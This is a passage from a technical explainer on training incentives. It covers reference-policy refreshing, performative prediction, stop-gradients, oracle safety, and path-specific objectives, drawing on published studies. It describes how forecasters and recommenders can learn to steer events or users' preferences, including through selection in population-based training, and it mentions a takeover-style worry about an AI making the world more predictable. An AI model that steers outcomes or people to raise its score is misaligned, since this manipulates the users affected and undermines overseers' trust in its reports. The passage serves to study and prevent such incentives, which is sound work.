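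With two responses, a uniform start, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, each stage run to convergence adds 2 to the log-odds of the better response. Its probability is 0.881 after one stage, 0.982 after two and 0.998 after three. The probability also keeps rising if each stage stops halfway to convergence in log-odds, reaching 0.881 after two stages and 0.982 after four.

Refreshing a target network doesn't have this effect, because discounting shrinks the copy's contribution to the target. The reference policy's log-odds φ are not discounted. Each stage ends at θ = φ + 1/β, which can't hold when θ = φ. A reference policy that follows the current one as a moving average has the same problem, because training can stop only when the two policies are equal, and the penalty then has no gradient to balance the reward. The value of β still affects how fast the policy moves, but it no longer limits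 how far the policy can move.

Repeated tilting also magnifies the effect of small errors in the reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and a reward model scores the worse one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.5, one stage raises the worse response's probability to 0.55, and 20 stages raise it to 0.982.

Refreshing the reference policy only partly is one way to keep a limit. If the new reference is proportional to π^a π_ref^(1−a), with a below 1, repeated stages converge to the KL-regularised solution for a penalty of β(1 − a). With a = 0.5 in the two-response example, the better response's probability rises from 0.881 to 0.953 after the first refresh and levels off at 0.982.

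## Stop-gradients used on purpose to remove an incentive

A model that forecasts events can influence them if people act on its forecasts. The full gradient of its score then includes a term that pushes the model to make events easier to predict. This is the incentive to steer events in performative prediction. Developers who want accurate forecasts without steering can use a stop-gradient to drop that term, deliberately changing the fixed point of training.

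### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

A scoring rule gives a forecast p a score once the event has happened (y = 1) or failed to happen (y = 0). Let S(p, q) be the expected score when the event's true probability is q. The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than q itself, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Two strictly proper rules are

Quadratic: 1 − (p − y)²

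Logarithmic: log p if y = 1, log(1 − p) if y = 0

The logarithmic score is the usual loss for pretraining language models with its sign reversed.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honest forecasts only if the forecast can't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when this assumption fails. Let f(p) be the event's true probability after the forecaster announces p. A forecast p is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, meaning it is accurate once announced.

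For example, suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected quadratic score of a forecast p is then 0.7 + 0.1p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6, which scores 0.76, but the score is highest at p = 1. The forecaster therefore does best by calling the event certain, although its true probability is then 0.8.

The table shows results for different slopes of f, which measure the forecast's influence. In every case, 0.6 is the only self-fulfilling forecast. Each cell gives the best-scoring forecast, followed by the true probability once that forecast is made.

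| Slope of f | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 1, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.87 |

To see why this happens under every proper rule, let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p. For any strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, and with g as its derivative,

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

Replacing q with f(p) and differentiating gives

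g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

The first part pulls the forecast towards the true probability. The second part rewards shifting the event's probability towards values where accurate forecasts score higher. For the quadratic score, g(p) = 2p − 1, so the second part pushes the forecast away from ½ when f has a positive slope.

At a self-fulfilling forecast, the first part is zero, but the second is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or G is flat. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if f is a randomly drawn smooth function, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never self-fulfilling. They also show that any strictly proper rule can fail even when f dampens the forecast's influence and has only one self-fulfilling forecast.

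Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022) explains the incentive by analogy with a betting market. A trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins has a stake in the result. It may be worth the trader's while to buy more at a loss if doing so raises the price and the higher price makes the candidate more likely to win.

The highest-scoring forecast can be nearly accurate and still far from the self-fulfilling one. In an example from the Oesterheld and colleagues supplement, 0.8 is the only self-fulfilling forecast, but for forecasts p below 0.8, the event's resulting probability f(p) stays close to p. A forecast of 0 gives the event a probability of 0.024 and earns a quadratic score of 0.976, compared with 0.84 for a forecast of 0.8. An accuracy check would show only a small error, although the forecaster has made a likely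 event very unlikely.

Choosing a different scoring rule only partly helps. For a yes-or-no event, a rule with G(p) = exp(Kp) makes the best forecast exceed the true probability by f′/K, unless the forecast reaches 0 or 1. If the slope f′ is 0.5, K = 50 reduces the error to 0.01. But this rule penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily near ⅔ as near ½, so a model trained on it may learn little about probabilities near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f whose slope is within a given limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive, but for a more specific model of how forecasts affect events.

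### Detaching the world's response

With a stop-gradient on f(p), the second part of the derivative disappears and the update is

g′(p)(f(p) − p)

If g′ is positive, this is zero exactly at the self-fulfilling forecasts. Retraining fully on the outcomes of each forecast replaces p with f(p). In the first example, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, and converges to 0.6.

Near a self-fulfilling forecast, as before, full retraining converges if the slope of f is between −1 and 1, and small gradient steps converge if it is below 1. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient steps converge locally if f magnifies small changes by less than γ/β, where γ and β are lower and upper limits on the curvature of G at that forecast. For the quadratic score the ratio is 1, so f only has to shrink small changes.

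Ordinary supervised training already includes this stop-gradient, because the program stores the outcome y as data. Reinforcement learning on the same score brings back the incentive to influence y. If a language model writes its forecast as text and receives the score as a reward, REINFORCE makes high-scoring forecasts more likely, whether the score came from accuracy or from influencing y. Detaching the reward changes nothing, because its value already includes the effect of that influence. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the quadratic score, the model would learn to answer 1. The calibration reward in the previous section avoided this problem because the model's answers couldn't change which option was right.

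Oesterheld and colleagues note that decoupled approval offers a way around this. The agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, which it sampled independently. A forecaster could similarly announce one forecast and receive a score for another. The second forecast doesn't affect the event, so only accuracy can raise its score.

Spreading the influence over many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson show that if an event responds to a weighted average of forecasts, each forecaster's error is at most proportional to its weight. If the first example had ten equally weighted forecasters, each would predict 0.611 at equilibrium, and the true probability would be 0.606.

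### The backwards-facing oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong described a "backwards-facing" oracle, which fits a model to past outcomes and uses that model to make its next prediction, without ever searching for the prediction that will score best.

In the simplest case, the oracle has no other information and uses the quadratic score, so its prediction is the average of the past outcomes. After n outcomes, the next one moves the average by

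(y − p)/(n + 1)

This is a detached gradient step with a shrinking step size. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a version that takes a gradient step on its average past loss. They prove that if its predictions converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is self-fulfilling. The result doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge.

An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how much can depend on the starting point. A newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

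f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope of f is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Only 0.6 is unstable, because the slope there is above 1. Retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and retraining from any forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9. If an oracle averages past outcomes, a few early bank runs could determine which forecast it settles on.

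The forecast with the highest quadratic score is 1, which causes a bank run with probability 0.946. A forecaster that maximised its score would choose this forecast from any starting point. The stop-gradient removes this incentive, but training can still end at a forecast of 0.9.

Predictions based on irrelevant information can also become self-fulfilling. If the oracle receives the date as input, it could learn to predict 0.1 on even days and 0.9 on odd days. Readers' reactions would then confirm both predictions.

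### The safety argument

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an oracle with a stop-gradient would probably be safer than one that maximises its score. The stop-gradient oracle reports its true beliefs, which they consider a better basis for decisions. It also doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to serve a goal, such as making the world more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns that the most predictable worlds may be those where humans are dead or controlled by a misaligned AI.

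The argument depends on four premises:

1. The training signal doesn't reward the forecast's effect on events.
2. The trained system also ignores that reward when it makes new forecasts.
3. Its forecasts settle at a self-fulfilling value.
4. That value is harmless.

Developers can check the first premise by examining the training procedure. Supervised training on historical data satisfies it because the model can't influence events that have already happened.

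The second premise is about what the model has learned, which the form of the update doesn't determine. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict the world as it will develop, or as it would develop without the prediction. It could also assume that some other oracle is making the prediction and so overlook its own influence. Historical data may fit all of these equally well. A model could also learn to pursue a high score by any means, since steering outcomes would never have helped or hurt its score during training.

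The third premise holds under the slope conditions, but a developer would rarely know f. If the response to forecasts is steep enough, the forecasts could oscillate or move away from every self-fulfilling value.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Treutlein and Hudson criticize their own proposal because an oracle with a stop-gradient may still search for a forecast that matches its own consequences. Some of these self-fulfilling forecasts could be very harmful, and which one the oracle finds depends on where it starts and how it searches. The premise is reasonable if there is only one such forecast and it is safe, or if nearly all of them are safe. Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle safest when it predicts only things it can't influence.

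### How selection restores the incentive

Even if no gradient step accounts for the model's influence, another part of training may reward that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with problems simple enough to make the incentive easy to detect.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next error. Plain gradient descent uses only the current error, so it should keep both predictions near zero.

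In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. The agent trains with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero. Each action's update therefore uses only the current reward, and the agent should learn to defect.

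Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training. Several learners train in parallel for a set number of steps. The program then ranks them by their loss or reward on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly changes every learner's learning rate.

The learners almost never exploited their influence without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. The loss and reward functions were the same in both cases. The gradient still left out the future benefit, but learners whose earlier actions had made their situation easier scored better and so ranked higher.

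The same would happen with the forecast in the first example. A forecaster that predicts 0.6 has an expected score of 0.76, and one that predicts 1 has 0.8. Selecting by score favours the second, even though no gradient passes through the world's response. Choosing hyperparameters or checkpoints by their results with real users could have a similar, probably weaker, effect on language models.

Cooperation can persist even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and agents in three of five runs kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its reward is high, and Q-learning credits the current action for a benefit that came from the previous one.

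To weaken the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, a method they call context swapping. A learner's influence on its copy then benefits the next learner placed there. With context swapping, results in both tests were close to those without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

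Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where users grew more interested in topics they saw and used the service more when it suited them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. These experiments used small models in simulated settings, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how strong it would be in a language model.

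### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to change the score itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to "delicate state", their term for a part of the world, such as users' political beliefs, that deliberate action can easily harm and that is hard to write a good reward for.

They draw a diagram of what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to control the delicate state Z only if a path of arrows runs from its action through Z to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts this path by scoring an action a as

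U(a, Z(ā))

Here ā is a default action and Z(ā) is the state it would have led to. The action can still earn reward in other ways, but not by changing Z.

In their small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific score is computed as if the person stays on the path, so the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, so it responds to the person's position but does not aim to change it.

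A stop-gradient on Z would have a similar effect on a single update. But a path-specific objective also changes the score's value, so an outer loop that selects by this score does not reward influence through Z. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' preferences as delicate and kept population-based training, but ranked the recommenders by how they would have scored if those preferences had followed a default course. Preferences drifted less than with ordinary selection, with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping reduced drift at first but later increased it.

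Preferences still changed a lot, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates the same kind of diagram to a formal definition of intention, in which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs through that outcome to the agent's reward. Cutting the path therefore removes the intention but leaves any side effects. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They regard stability as hard to prove.

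The default course Z(ā) is also hard to estimate. When an action's effects extend over several steps, experiments generally can't identify what would have happened to Z along a different path, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. For a chatbot, they would have to estimate how a user's beliefs would have developed in a conversation that never took place.
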